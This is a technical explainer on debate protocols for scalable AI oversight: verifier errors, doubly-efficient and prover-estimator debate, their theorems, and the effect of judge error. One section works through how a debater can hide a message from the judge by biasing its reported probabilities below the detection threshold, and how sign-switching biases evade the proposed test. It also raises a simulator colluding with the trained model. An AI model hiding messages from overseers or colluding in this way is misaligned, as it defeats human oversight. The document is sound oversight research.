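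Collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't reveal its errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies a checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Reward is the share of answers accepted, and it can rise while the share of correct answers falls. For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 10% to 30%, the share of correct answers falls from 45% to 42%. The paper proves that the complete training record would look the same whether all the accepted answers were correct or some were wrong, so no monitor that uses only this record can tell the two cases apart. The same reasoning applies to debate, because the transcripts and verdicts also depend only on the players and the judge.

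Outside information can break the tie. Moya and colleagues audit selected accepted answers to find out whether they are correct, then adjust the training updates accordingly. In their experiments, which included a language model, this reduced accepted errors and raised correctness. The audits need a source more reliable than the judge, and debate is meant for questions where such a source is scarce.

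### Matching the judging process and matching the truth

Answers can be systematically wrong even when a proof about the protocol is perfect, because the proof and the truth of the answers are separate claims. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues separates them using M, an ideal judging process that would take too much computation to run. M would write out every possible argument and counterargument and ask a simulated human judge about every final subquestion. Debate follows a single path through this tree of arguments and is meant to reach the same answer as M.

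The first claim is that near equilibrium, the trained model's answers match those of M after slight changes to M's inputs. The theorems about debate protocols address this mathematical claim. The second claim is that M's answers are true for most questions, even after such changes. Irving describes the same split in an online comment and notes that if people are systematically biased, the second claim can fail before the first matters. Here, the shortfalls and the gap belong to the first claim and β belongs to the second.

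For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues need the judge's inputs to be accurate. People's answers must have limited systematic error, and the model that simulates those people must copy them with limited systematic error. To measure the error in people's answers, they suggest trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare human judgements with known answers. They concede that the results may not carry over to fields without known answers, and that nobody knows how low the error has to be. With the simulating model, they worry mostly that it will deliberately misrepresent human judgement, possibly in collusion with the model in training.

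M could also be wrong when every final verdict is right. A dishonest debater could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim is true but the conclusion is false. A judge who sees only the final subquestions wouldn't notice. Some protocols catch this by cross-examining a debater on its earlier statements, but prover-estimator debate does not. Some correct answers, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project will fail, may also have no step-by-step argument, and M would miss them.

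In their 2026 paper on prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a version of the first claim and list protocols that reduce systematic human error as an open problem.

### Letting the critic overrule the judge

Irving's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a protocol that would tolerate some systematic error. It assumes the judge is wrong on at most a share β of the small questions drawn from a known distribution, but nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob tries to refute it. Before the debate, Bob chooses a rule that marks some of the small questions, covering no more than β of the distribution. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with his own.

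If Alice's statement is false and her argument relies on the judge's mistakes, Bob can mark the questions the judge got wrong and correct the answers. But a dishonest Bob can use the same power to replace correct answers with false ones, which makes true statements harder to defend. If the players have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that works despite both the judge's own mistakes and any set of changes Bob can make. An argument from many independent experiments might meet this condition, while a long proof in which every step is essential might not.

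The main difficulty is choosing the distribution of questions. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can steer towards strange questions that all fall within that 1%. Bob's allowance covers the judge's errors only if the assumption that people are rarely wrong holds for the distribution used to set it. Trainers can observe which questions the debaters produce, but they would then have to assume that people are rarely wrong about strange questions too.

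A commenter on Irving's post raised a related objection about true statements. Suppose the distribution covers a million small questions and only 100 of them bear on the statement in dispute. A 1% allowance lets Bob mark 10,000 questions, so he can rewrite all 100, and any argument from Alice would fail. The commenter's own example was whether a particular computer program ever halts, since the questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of those about all programs.

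Bob's rule is also too large to write down, since it has to cover every possible question. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob before the debate and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. The trainers would reset the copy after each question to keep its answers consistent, and test it on random questions to check that it doesn't mark too many. But the copy would have to work out in advance which of the judge's answers are likely to be wrong, which may be very hard. Irving was also unsure how much of the result would hold for debaters with limited computing power.

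Someone also has to choose β. When a reader asked how an experiment could measure it without known answers, one reply suggested paying larger teams with more time and expertise for more careful judgements, and comparing these with the ordinary ones. This works only if the careful judges don't share the ordinary judges' biases. The other suggestion was to raise β until the protocol stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. This finds the largest β at which the protocol still makes progress, which may be smaller than the judge's real error rate.

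## Doubly-efficient debate: a constant payoff gap at a high judging cost

In the simple recursive debate, the payoff gap shrinks every time the debaters split a claim, so a long argument leaves almost no limit on dishonest answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) proved that the rules of doubly-efficient debate keep the gap at 1/5 however long the argument is. "Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge can do their work in a realistic amount of time. But Alice has to write out her whole argument, and the judge may have to answer one small question millions of times.

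### The protocol

The rules apply to questions that someone could settle by following a written plan in which some steps need human judgement. The paper's example is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search the literature, use judgement to leave out studies with clear flaws, and run the statistics on the rest.

If judges always gave the same answer to the same question, Alice would write out every step, Bob would point to one he considers wrong, and the judge would check it with at most one judgement. An honest Alice would always win, and a dishonest one would always lose to a Bob who had worked through the plan himself, so the payoff gap would be 1.

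Real judges disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each judgement as the answer of a person drawn at random. "Does this study have a clear flaw?" then has no single answer, only a probability, say 3/4, that a judge will say yes. Alice can be wrong only about that probability. The debate goes through the plan one step at a time:

1. Alice reports the probability that the next step comes out as yes, given the steps so far.
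2. The debaters draw the outcome using that probability. Each side supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and drop the whole part. The step comes out as yes if the result is no greater than Alice's figure. The result is random as long as one of the two numbers is, so neither debater can fix the draw alone.
3. Bob lets the debate continue, or he stops it and disputes Alice's latest report.
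4. If Bob stops it, the judge samples the disputed step many times and compares the share of yeses with Alice's figure. Alice wins if the two are close enough.
5. If Bob never stops it, the outcome of the last step is the verdict.

Suppose Alice leaves out a study and reports a 3/4 chance that a judge would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the trainers ask human raters whether the study has a clear flaw. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 3/4, even though about a quarter of the raters see no clear flaw.

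### The K-Lipschitz condition

Small errors in the reports must not add up to a wrong answer, so the theorem requires the plan to be *K-Lipschitz*. This means that if no single judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability that the plan ends in yes changes by less than K × δ, whatever the question. The smaller K is, the less these errors can change that probability.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast an average with an exclusive or, which is yes when an odd number of answers are yes. Suppose a plan collects 1,000 judgements and returns one of them at random. If every judgement's probability moves by 0.1 percentage points, the plan's moves by at most 0.1 points, so K is about 1. Now suppose the plan returns the exclusive or of the judgements, and every judge would certainly say no. Giving each judgement a 0.1% chance of flipping raises the probability of a yes from 0 to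 43%, so K is about 1,000. A proof that fails if any of its 1,000 steps fails is just as sensitive. If judges go from certain of every step to 99.9% certain, the chance that the whole proof passes falls from 100% to 37%.

For any plan with T steps, K is at most proportional to T, so the condition helps only if K is much smaller than T.

The same condition limits the damage from some kinds of judge error. If tired or slightly biased raters shift the probability of each judgement by at most δ, the plan's answer shifts by less than Kδ, which reduces the payoff gap by at most 2Kδ. With K = 1 and δ = 0.05, the gap is still at least 0.1. With K = 10, the proof guarantees no gap once δ reaches 0.01. The condition doesn't help if the judges are reliably wrong about even one type of judgement, because δ is then close to 1.

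### The theorem and the limit it gives

The theorem assumes that the plan reaches the right answer more than 2/3 of the time when real judges supply every judgement. A debater who argues honestly for the right answer then wins at least 3/5 of the time, whatever the opponent does. Even with unlimited computing power, a debater arguing for a wrong answer wins at most 2/5 of the time against an honest opponent, so the payoff gap is 1/5.

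The difference between 2/3 and 3/5 comes from three allowances in the proof:

- Small misreports that go undisputed can shift the plan's answer by up to 1/150.
- The judge's sample misleads the judge at most 1 time in 50.
- An honest Alice makes a large enough error in estimating a probability in at most 1 debate in 50.

Her chance of winning is therefore at least (2/3 − 1/150) × 49/50 × 49/50 ≈ 0.634, which the theorem rounds down to 3/5. The corresponding allowances for a dishonest Alice add up to exactly 2/5.

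Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove these win rates but don't derive a limit on the dishonest fraction. The general inequality gives one if Alice chooses which side to argue. When she answers no, the debate uses the same plan with its final answer reversed. With a gap of 1/5 and neither shortfall above α, the dishonest fraction is at most 10α. This limit holds even if Alice wins some correct answers far more often than others, because the comparison only uses the questions she answers dishonestly. On those questions, she would win at least 3/5 of the debates by answering honestly, while an honest Bob would hold her dishonest answers to at most 2/5.

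If the debate preserved the plan's own rates of 2/3 and 1/3 exactly, the gap would be 1/3 and the limit would be 6α. The table compares these with two easier cases. The 99% row is for a more reliable plan with the same K, using the same proof.

| Case | Honest side wins at least | Dishonest side wins at most | Limit on the dishonest fraction | Limit if α = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges always agree | 1 | 0 | 2α | 6% |
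| Plan is right 99% of the time | 0.94 | 0.08 | 2.3α | 7% |
| Plan is right 2/3 of the time, and the debate loses nothing | 0.67 | 0.33 | 6α | 18% |
| The theorem as stated | 0.60 | 0.40 | 10α | 30% |

The limit in the last row is weak mostly because the plan may be wrong a third of the time. Trainers can also widen the gap by running several debates on each question and rewarding the side that wins most of them. With 21 debates, the honest side wins the majority at least 83% of the time and the limit falls to about 3α, but the judge may have to do up to 21 times as much work.

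The proof is well supported, since *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* formalizes it in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step. The formalization covers the correctness of the protocol and the number of judgements each side uses, but not memory, and its constants differ from the paper's. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the result "a fairly simple theorem".

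### What the judge has to do

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, point out that earlier theory established which problems debate can solve but did not analyse how much human judging it takes in practice. They propose counting the bits that a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. In the 2023 theorem, the number of judgements is proportional to K², with a large constant, and does not depend on the length of the argument.

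The protocol sets a precision d = 150K, and the judge samples the disputed step 192 × d² × log 100 times. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, this is 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million samples. In the caffeine example, trainers would need about 20 million ratings of a single study to settle one dispute. The judge draws these samples only if Bob stops the debate, and otherwise makes no judgements.

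Much of this number comes from constants chosen for convenience in the proof. The 192 comes from a general inequality about how far a sample average can stray from the true probability. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard alternative, gives the same guarantee with 32, which cuts the judge's work by a factor of six. The 150 limits the effect of undisputed misreports to 1/150. Replacing it with 15 raises that limit to 1/15 and cuts the judge's work by a factor of 100. The same proof then guarantees win rates of 0.576 and 0.46, so the limit on the dishonest fraction rises from 10α to about 17α.

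| K | Samples with the paper's constants | Samples with both changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 million | 33,000 |
| 10 | 2 billion | 3.3 million |
| 100 | 200 billion | 330 million |
| 1,000 | 20 trillion | 33 billion |

When a judge checks a report by sampling, the number of samples needed grows with K², and better constants can't change that. If errors in a judgement can be magnified K times, the judge has to know its probability to within a fraction of 1/K, and estimating a proportion ten times more precisely takes about a hundred times as many samples.

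Following the plan with real judges would take at most T judgements, one for each step. For K = 1, the debate therefore saves judging only if the plan has more than 20 million steps, or 33,000 with both changes. For fragile plans, where K is close to T, the debate never saves judging. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accordingly describe the savings as worthwhile when K is much smaller than the square root of T, and consider a constant K the most interesting case.

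In the paper's setup, humans judge debates only during training. When people use the trained model, the debate still runs, but without human feedback, and they trust Alice's answer unless Bob stops the debate.

### The price of writing everything down

The gap stays constant because Bob can see every step instead of picking a branch at random. Alice commits to a report at each step, and an honest Bob who has estimated the same probabilities can stop at the first report that is badly wrong.

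Both debaters therefore have to work through an argument in which a person could judge each step. In the proof, the honest strategy estimates every reported probability from its own samples of simulated human judgements, which the models generate from what they have learned about how people judge. With the paper's constants, a plan with 1,000 steps and K = 1 needs about 50 million simulated judgements per step, or 50 billion in all. A trained model might be able to state the probabilities directly, but it would still have to write the 1,000 steps.

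*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the 2023 paper, describes this as the main limitation. An AI system may reach an answer through shortcuts learned in training that people can't judge. Converting them into steps that people can judge might make the argument enormously longer. In the post's example, the converted argument is about as long as a language model's entire training data, while the model's own heuristics take far less time. The theorem still holds for such an argument, but no debater could write it.

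The post considers letting the debaters expand only the disputed part of a short argument. This reduces how much they write but brings back the obfuscated arguments problem, which prover-estimator debate was designed to avoid.

### Winning debates while passing on chosen information

The judge has to tolerate small misreports, because Alice's estimates are never exact, even when she is honest. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can use this tolerance to send a message without causing any wrong verdicts.

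Each debater has two objectives. The *task objective* is to win the debate, and the *latent objective* is some other effect the debater wants the exchange to have. A strategy is *task-admissible* if it wins at least a chosen share of the time. In *task-admissible latent optimisation*, the debater picks the admissible strategy with the highest weighted sum of the two objectives.

The latent objective is *hidden-hypothesis disclosure*, the number of bits of information the judge's view of the debate gives about something the question didn't ask. For example, Alice might be debating whether a bridge is unsafe while also wanting to convey that poor maintenance caused the damage. She can prove that the bridge is unsafe with evidence that also points to poor maintenance.

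In the 2023 protocol, Alice does this by adding a small bias b to every probability she reports if the hidden hypothesis is true and subtracting b if it is false. As long as b is below 1/(16d), she wins about as often as the plan itself ends in yes. For a plan that does so 2/3 of the time, Holland and colleagues prove that she wins between 65% and 68% of her debates against an honest Bob, with or without the bias. With K = 1, the bias can be up to 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. Bob stops the debate only when his estimate differs from hers by 1/300. If her bias is clearly larger than that, he catches her almost every time.

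The disclosure grows in proportion to b²T, where b is the bias and T is the number of rounds, until there is nothing left to disclose. The paper's discussion section omits the square, but the theorem and its proof include it. The result assumes that the hypothesis is initially uncertain and that no step's probability is within 0.01 of 0 or 1.

Suppose every step is an even coin flip, the judge knows this, and Alice uses the largest bias permitted for K = 1. Each step reveals almost nothing, but after 5.76 million steps the expected number of yeses is 4,800 higher if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, while chance typically moves the count by about 1,200. A judge who knew what to look for could guess the hypothesis correctly about 98% of the time. Revealing this much takes a very long debate, and a longer one for larger K, because the permitted bias shrinks as K grows.

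A single disputed report can reveal the message to anyone who knows the code. If Alice estimates from 1,000 samples, her honest figure has at most three decimal places. A bias of 0.0004 turns an estimate of 0.500 into 0.5004 or 0.4996, and the fourth decimal place then reveals the hypothesis.

The choice among correct answers can also convey information. In another of the paper's examples, a program must return any one of several marked entries in a list. If it searches one half of the list slightly more often when the hypothesis is true, the position of the entry it returns is evidence about the hypothesis, even though every answer is correct.

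Holland and colleagues doubt that rewarding accurate reports would solve this, since a debater's gain from its latent objective may outweigh the penalty. They propose letting Bob dispute a pattern over the last W rounds as well as a single report. If he disputes a pattern, the judge samples all W steps again and sums the differences between the results and Alice's reports. Honest errors partly cancel, so their sum grows with √W, while the sum from a constant bias grows in proportion to W. An Alice with no bias still wins at least 3/5 of her debates when she is right. An Alice whose bias is at least 1/(d√W) wins at most 1 in 150.

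Catching a bias of 1/(16d) this way takes a window of 256 rounds. With K = 1 and the paper's constants, the judge would draw about 11 billion samples, more than 500 times as many as for an ordinary dispute. The test would still miss biases below the new threshold. It would also miss a bias that switched sign in a prearranged pattern, because the differences in the window would cancel, but a judge who knew the pattern could still read the message. Holland and colleagues claim protection only against the strategy they studied and don't claim that the transcript reveals nothing else.

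None of this affects the limit on dishonest answers. Alice can send her message in every debate while answering every question correctly, so her dishonest fraction is zero. Her shortfall may also be close to zero, because the bias hardly changes how often she wins. Training that rewards only winning therefore gives her little reason to stop. The message doesn't have to be true either. Holland and colleagues mention a variant in which the debater tries to move the judge's beliefs towards a target it chooses. An engineer could then correctly conclude that a bridge is unsafe but blame the wrong people for it.

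## Prover-estimator debate: an error rate from an approximate equilibrium

Doubly-efficient debate keeps the payoff gap at 1/5, but Alice has to write out every step of her argument. Prover-estimator debate lets her write out a single branch. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under these rules and with suitable arguments, an Alice close enough to her best policy answers fewer than 5% of questions dishonestly. If she splits her claim five times, close enough means a training shortfall below 2.4 millionths of the largest reward in the game.

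### How a false argument can hide its flaw

Suppose the question is whether a certain 617-digit number is prime. Alice and Bob both know that it isn't, because they can run the Miller-Rabin test, which quickly recognises composite numbers without finding their factors. Neither can find the factors, because nobody knows a fast way to factor numbers of this kind, and RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

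Alice claims that the number is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and makes ten subclaims, each stating that one range contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one subclaim is false, but he can't tell which. He picks one, Alice divides that range into ten smaller ones, and he has to guess again. By the time the ranges are small enough for the judge to check, Bob has almost certainly picked a range that contains no factor, so the judge finds that Alice's last subclaim is true. If Bob could pick the right range every time, he could factor the number.

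Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update*, after testing debate with human debaters and judges. They used a similar example only as an illustration, because an honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. They were more worried about the physics questions in their experiments because, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument with a hidden flaw for every question.

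A debater can pick a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong, then argue that the subclaim implies the answer. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed enough false subclaims to support almost anything. Neither side knows which subclaims are false.

The judge can't reject every long argument in which one error would be fatal, because honest arguments often look the same. Two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano expanded less than halfway already had about 30 subclaims, and the largest disagreement at the ends was between 100% and 96%. The judge often needed at least 99% confidence to side with the honest debater. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in an argument that hides a flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that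 a judge can trust only arguments in which a random search would find a flaw if there was one.

### Bob gives probabilities and Alice picks the path

In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives probabilities that Alice's claims are true, and Alice has to find one that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Bob doesn't have to find the flaw in Alice's argument, and he wins if neither player can locate it.

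1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. A computer draws yes or no with that probability. Alice earns a small opening reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including the chance that several of them are false together.
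4. The computer draws an answer to each subclaim from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the claim would then be true. The result is 1 or 0. Alice earns the difference between the result and Bob's earlier probability if she named the right direction, and loses the difference if she named the wrong one.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim as the claim.
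6. After d splits, the judge answers the last subclaim directly. Alice again earns or loses the difference between the answer and Bob's probability.

Bob's payoff is the negative of Alice's. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and two splits, the opening reward is 1/64, the differences at the two splits have weights 1/16 and 1/4, and the difference from the judge's answer has weight 1.

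If Bob is always right, all the differences are zero and Alice earns only the opening reward. This reward is 1/ρ^(d+1) for a correct answer and zero for a dishonest one, so the payoff gap is 1/ρ^(d+1).

In the example of the 617-digit number, Bob gives a 0% chance that the number is prime. When Alice makes her ten ranges, he gives each a 10% chance of containing the smaller factor. If Alice has no idea where the factor is and says that 10% is too high for one range, she is right nine times in ten and gains 0.1 each time, but she loses 0.9 the tenth time. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too low" also averages zero, so her false argument earns nothing on average, even though Bob never found the flaw.

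This depends on Bob knowing as much as Alice does. If Alice had made the number by multiplying two primes, she would know which range held the smaller one. She would say that 10% was too low and gain 0.9. When a commenter on the online summary of the protocol asked about this case, Irving replied that the theory assumes both players have the same heuristics, as they would if they were copies of the same model. He added that a much stronger Alice can be expected to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

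### Stability

An honest argument from Alice also fails if Bob's small doubts about its subclaims add up to a large doubt about the main claim. A breakdown into subclaims is *ρ-stable* if an error of at most ε in Bob's probability for each subclaim leads to an error of at most ρ × ε in his probability for the main claim.

For example, suppose a claim is true if more than half of twelve published studies correctly support it, and eight of them do. The claim fails only if at least two of the eight are wrong, because six out of twelve is not a majority. Suppose Bob's probability for each study is off by 1 percentage point. He does the most harm by pairing the possible errors, with a 1% chance that studies 1 and 2 are both wrong, a 1% chance that studies 3 and 4 are both wrong, and so on. Each study then has a 1% chance of being wrong, but the majority has a 4% chance of failing. No other arrangement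 makes failure more likely, so ρ is 4.

A two-thirds majority of a larger set of studies also gives a ρ of about 4. If only seven of the twelve studies supported the claim, one error would overturn it and ρ would be 7. Li and colleagues give the example of 50 supporting papers out of 99, where ρ is 50. A proof with 30 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 30.

Stability is what lets an honest Alice profit from Bob's mistakes. Take the eight supporting studies with a single split and ρ = 4. If Bob is honest, Alice earns the opening reward of 1/16, or 0.0625. Suppose he says instead that the claim has only a 20% chance of being true. Her expected opening reward falls to 0.0125. Alice says that 20% is too low, and Bob has two main options:

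- He can give the right probabilities for the studies. The draw then shows the claim to be true, and Alice earns (1 − 0.2)/4 = 0.2.
- He can give probabilities that agree with his 20%. His error on the claim is 80 points, so stability means that he is off by at least 20 points on some study. Alice picks that study, the judge rules on it, and she earns at least 0.2.

Either way, Alice earns at least 0.2125, more than three times her reward against an honest Bob. Splitting a claim can shrink Bob's error by at most a factor of four, and the reward for catching it grows by the same factor, so he gains nothing by delaying when Alice catches him.

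### The correction to the 2025 preprint

The 2025 preprint used a faulty definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects. The old definition considered only cases where Bob's probability for each subclaim stays within ε of the truth whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims. Pairing his doubts violates that condition, because once study 1 proves wrong, Bob's probability that study 2 is wrong jumps from 1% to 100%. If Bob can't pair his doubts, errors of 1 percentage point make the majority fail at most about 0.27% of the time, so the same breakdown has a ρ of about 0.27 under the old definition.

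The preprint could then require ρ to be below 1, which means that errors shrink at every split. But the rules always let Bob put a 1% chance on a combination of wrong answers that overturns the claim, so 1-point errors on the subclaims can become at least a 1-point error on the claim. The corrected definition limits only each subclaim's overall probability, so ρ is at least 1 for any claim that wrong answers to its subclaims could overturn.

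The correction admits more kinds of argument. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) online summary of the preprint, Elizabeth Barnes called the old definition "pretty strong" because it excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. The corrected theorem covers such a proof, with ρ equal to the number of subclaims at each split, but it does no better than a simple recursive debate in which Bob picks a part at random. If Alice splits the proof into q necessary parts d times, the gap is 1/q^(d+1), compared with 1/q^d for the simple debate.

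The protocol helps when the number of subclaims in a breakdown is much larger than its ρ. With twelve subclaims and ρ = 4, the gap after ten splits is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, about 15,000 times larger than with random picking.

The correction also changes how fast the rewards grow each round. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, they grew by a factor of at least 1/ε, which is 100 when ε is 1%. In the corrected version, the factor is ρ.

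### Theorem 6.1: what honest and dishonest play can earn

Theorem 6.1 has one part for each player.

*Completeness.* Alice has an honest policy whose expected reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on every question for which she has a ρ-stable breakdown and can answer all of its subclaims correctly. This bound holds however much computing power Bob has.

*Soundness.* For every policy Alice might use, some Bob of limited size can hold her average reward to at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here γ is her dishonest fraction, and η is a small error that shrinks as Bob's size limit grows. This bound doesn't require stability and holds even if Alice makes arguments that nobody can check.

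Up to a constant, the Bob in the soundness proof needs q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η² elementary steps, where n is the length of the question in bits. At any step he may ask what Alice would answer. The proof builds him by starting with estimates that give every combination of answers the same probability, then correcting them repeatedly. Whenever a simple test that uses Alice's policy can tell his estimates from the true answers on average, a correction moves them towards the truth. This method is called online gradient descent, and a standard result guarantees that no such test is left after a limited number of corrections. Alice then can't predict the direction of his errors well enough to earn more than a tiny amount per round.

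Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each correction needs the true answers. The theorem therefore proves only that a good Bob of limited size exists, but training still has to find one. In the comments on the summary, Jacob Pfau asked Barnes whether she thought this result was too weak to matter in practice.

Bob's size is also a problem because it grows exponentially with q, the number of subclaims. He has to give a probability to each of the 2^q combinations of answers. The formula for his size includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 4,096 for four subclaims, about 69 billion for the twelve studies, and about 2.5 × 10⁸⁹ for 99 papers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require q to be a constant, but the protocol improves most on random picking when there are many subclaims. The formula gives a size that is always enough, and a smaller Bob may do as well on real arguments.

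### Theorem 6.2: from rewards to a share of dishonest answers

Theorem 6.2 uses these two results to bound the dishonest fraction. It follows the reasoning behind the general inequality γ ≤ (α₁ + α₂)/Δ, with gap Δ = 1/ρ^(d+1), and adds allowances for Bob's limited size and for questions that an honest Alice can't handle. It assumes that each player's shortfall is below α in the approximate Stackelberg equilibrium described earlier, where Alice leads. It also assumes that stable breakdowns exist on all but a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, and that Alice can answer all the subclaims on all but the same share.

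1. Suppose that the trained Alice answers a fraction γ of the questions dishonestly. By soundness, some Bob holds her to (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η. The trained Bob comes within α of the best reply, so she earns at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η + α.
2. By completeness, an honest policy earns her 1/ρ^(d+1) on all but 2ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions. If she loses about 1 on each of the others, her average is still at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1), even against Bob's best reply.
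3. Alice's trained policy also comes within α of her best, so the second figure can't exceed the first by more than α. This gives (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1) ≤ (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η + 2α.

Multiplying by ρ^(d+1) and rearranging gives

γ ≤ 2ε + ηρ^(d+1) + 2αρ^(d+1)

The term 2ε accounts for the questions on which Alice has no stable breakdown or can't answer the subclaims. The term ηρ^(d+1) accounts for Bob's limited computing power, and 2αρ^(d+1) accounts for incomplete training, with αρ^(d+1) for each player. If η = ε/ρ^(d+1) and α < η, the three terms are 2ε, ε and less than 2ε, so γ is below 5ε.

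For ε = 1%, the limit is therefore 5%. This table shows what it requires when ρ is 4.

| Number of splits (d) | Honest Alice's reward per question | Shortfall must be below | 1/η², a factor in Bob's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 million |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 170 billion |
| 10 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |

Each extra split divides the permitted shortfall by 4 and multiplies the factor in Bob's size by 16. With five splits, the shortfall condition lets neither player gain more than the equivalent of one full final reward in about 410,000 debates. With ten splits, the limit is one in about 420 million, and checking that a shortfall is this small takes a very large number of debates. Li and colleagues proved that any protocol that uses human judgement only as a black box has an overhead that grows with ρ^d.

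The shortfall column also gives the largest share of questions that may lack stable breakdowns, and the largest share on which Alice may fail to answer the subclaims. With five splits, each share can be at most about 2.4 in a million. That is a strict condition for a pool of real questions such as code changes, and training can't relax it. If 1% of the questions had no stable breakdown, Alice might lose about 1 on each of them, and the 2ε term would be at least 40.96, so the bound would set no limit.

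The limit rises gradually as the shortfall passes the threshold. With five splits, ε = 1% and η = ε/ρ^(d+1), the limit is 3.8% for a shortfall of 10⁻⁶, 11% for 10⁻⁵ and 85% for 10⁻⁴.

### Systematic errors by the judge

Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't calculate the effect of judge error. Their theorems have no term for it because they define the correct answer to a final subclaim as whatever the judge says. The calculation below repeats their proofs with one change. It assumes that in at most a share β of debates, either player can lead the debate to a final subclaim that the judge reliably gets wrong.

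The result depends on what Bob is predicting. Suppose first that he gives the true probabilities. The change then affects both parts of Theorem 6.1:

- In the proof of soundness (Lemma A.4), Alice gains almost nothing in the final round. With a judge she can mislead, she can name the direction of the judge's mistake and earn up to 1 in each of the affected debates. This adds up to β to her average reward.
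- In the proof of completeness (Lemma A.5), an honest Alice always names the direction of the truth. When the judge rules against the truth, she can lose up to 1, which takes up to β from her average reward.

With both changes, the limit becomes

γ ≤ 2ε + ηρ^(d+1) + 2αρ^(d+1) + 2βρ^(d+1)

The new term is large because the final reward is about 1 while an honest answer earns 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and five splits, one misled verdict earns Alice as much as 4,096 honest answers. If β is 1%, the term adds 32 percentage points to the limit with one split and more than 8,000 with five, so with five splits the inequality no longer limits the dishonest fraction. For the term to add at most 1 point with five splits, β would have to be below about one debate in 820,000.

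Random errors have a similar effect if Bob ignores them. If a judge errs at random 1% of the time, the judge's average answer differs from Bob's estimate by 0.01, in a direction that Alice can predict. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* leaves the judging process to filter out this noise by sampling enough answers.

However, Bob's payoff depends on the judge's answer, so training gives him a reason to predict the judge instead of the truth. If he learns to do this, Alice gains nothing from the judge's mistakes, and Theorem 6.2 applies unchanged. But the theorem then limits how often Alice disagrees with the answer that the judge's rulings imply, which may be false. The share of questions on which that answer is false has to be added to the 5%.

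That share depends on how the judge's mistakes are correlated. In the example of the twelve studies, suppose the judge wrongly rejects each supporting study 1% of the time. The majority is then wrong on about 0.27% of questions if the mistakes are independent, but on 4% if they fall in pairs, as in the worst case for stability. Each further split can multiply the worst-case share by four, while independent mistakes mostly cancel.

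Bob may also be unable to predict the judge. Charlie Steiner, in a comment on the summary, imagined a judge who always finds claims with positive sentiment probable and those with negative sentiment improbable. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can word them to make the judge's answers inconsistent. Bob then has to disagree with either the judge or his own earlier estimate, and she can catch him either way.

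Suppose Alice can always choose between a breakdown that makes the claim come out true and one that makes it come out false. Bob's safest estimate for the claim is then 50%. At the first split, Alice chooses a breakdown, names the matching direction, and earns half of 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4, this is twice what an honest answer earns, and she earns it whether her original answer was true or false.

### When no stable argument exists

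Suppose Alice's true claim rests on a proof with 30 necessary steps, the rewards grow by only 4 each round, and she can split the claim into steps once. Bob says exactly one step is wrong and each is equally likely to be wrong. He is therefore certain that the proof fails, though his probability for each step is only 3.3 percentage points too low. Alice earns no opening reward, and because Bob's estimates are consistent, she earns nothing at the split either. In the final round she picks a step and the judge confirms it. She earns 1/30, or 0.033, about half of what an honest answer should earn.

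Alice still gets more reward for an honest answer than for a dishonest one, for which a good Bob would keep her reward close to zero. But the loss grows quickly with the number of splits. If each of five splits had 30 necessary parts, the same tactic would reduce her reward from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and training would give her almost no incentive to answer honestly.

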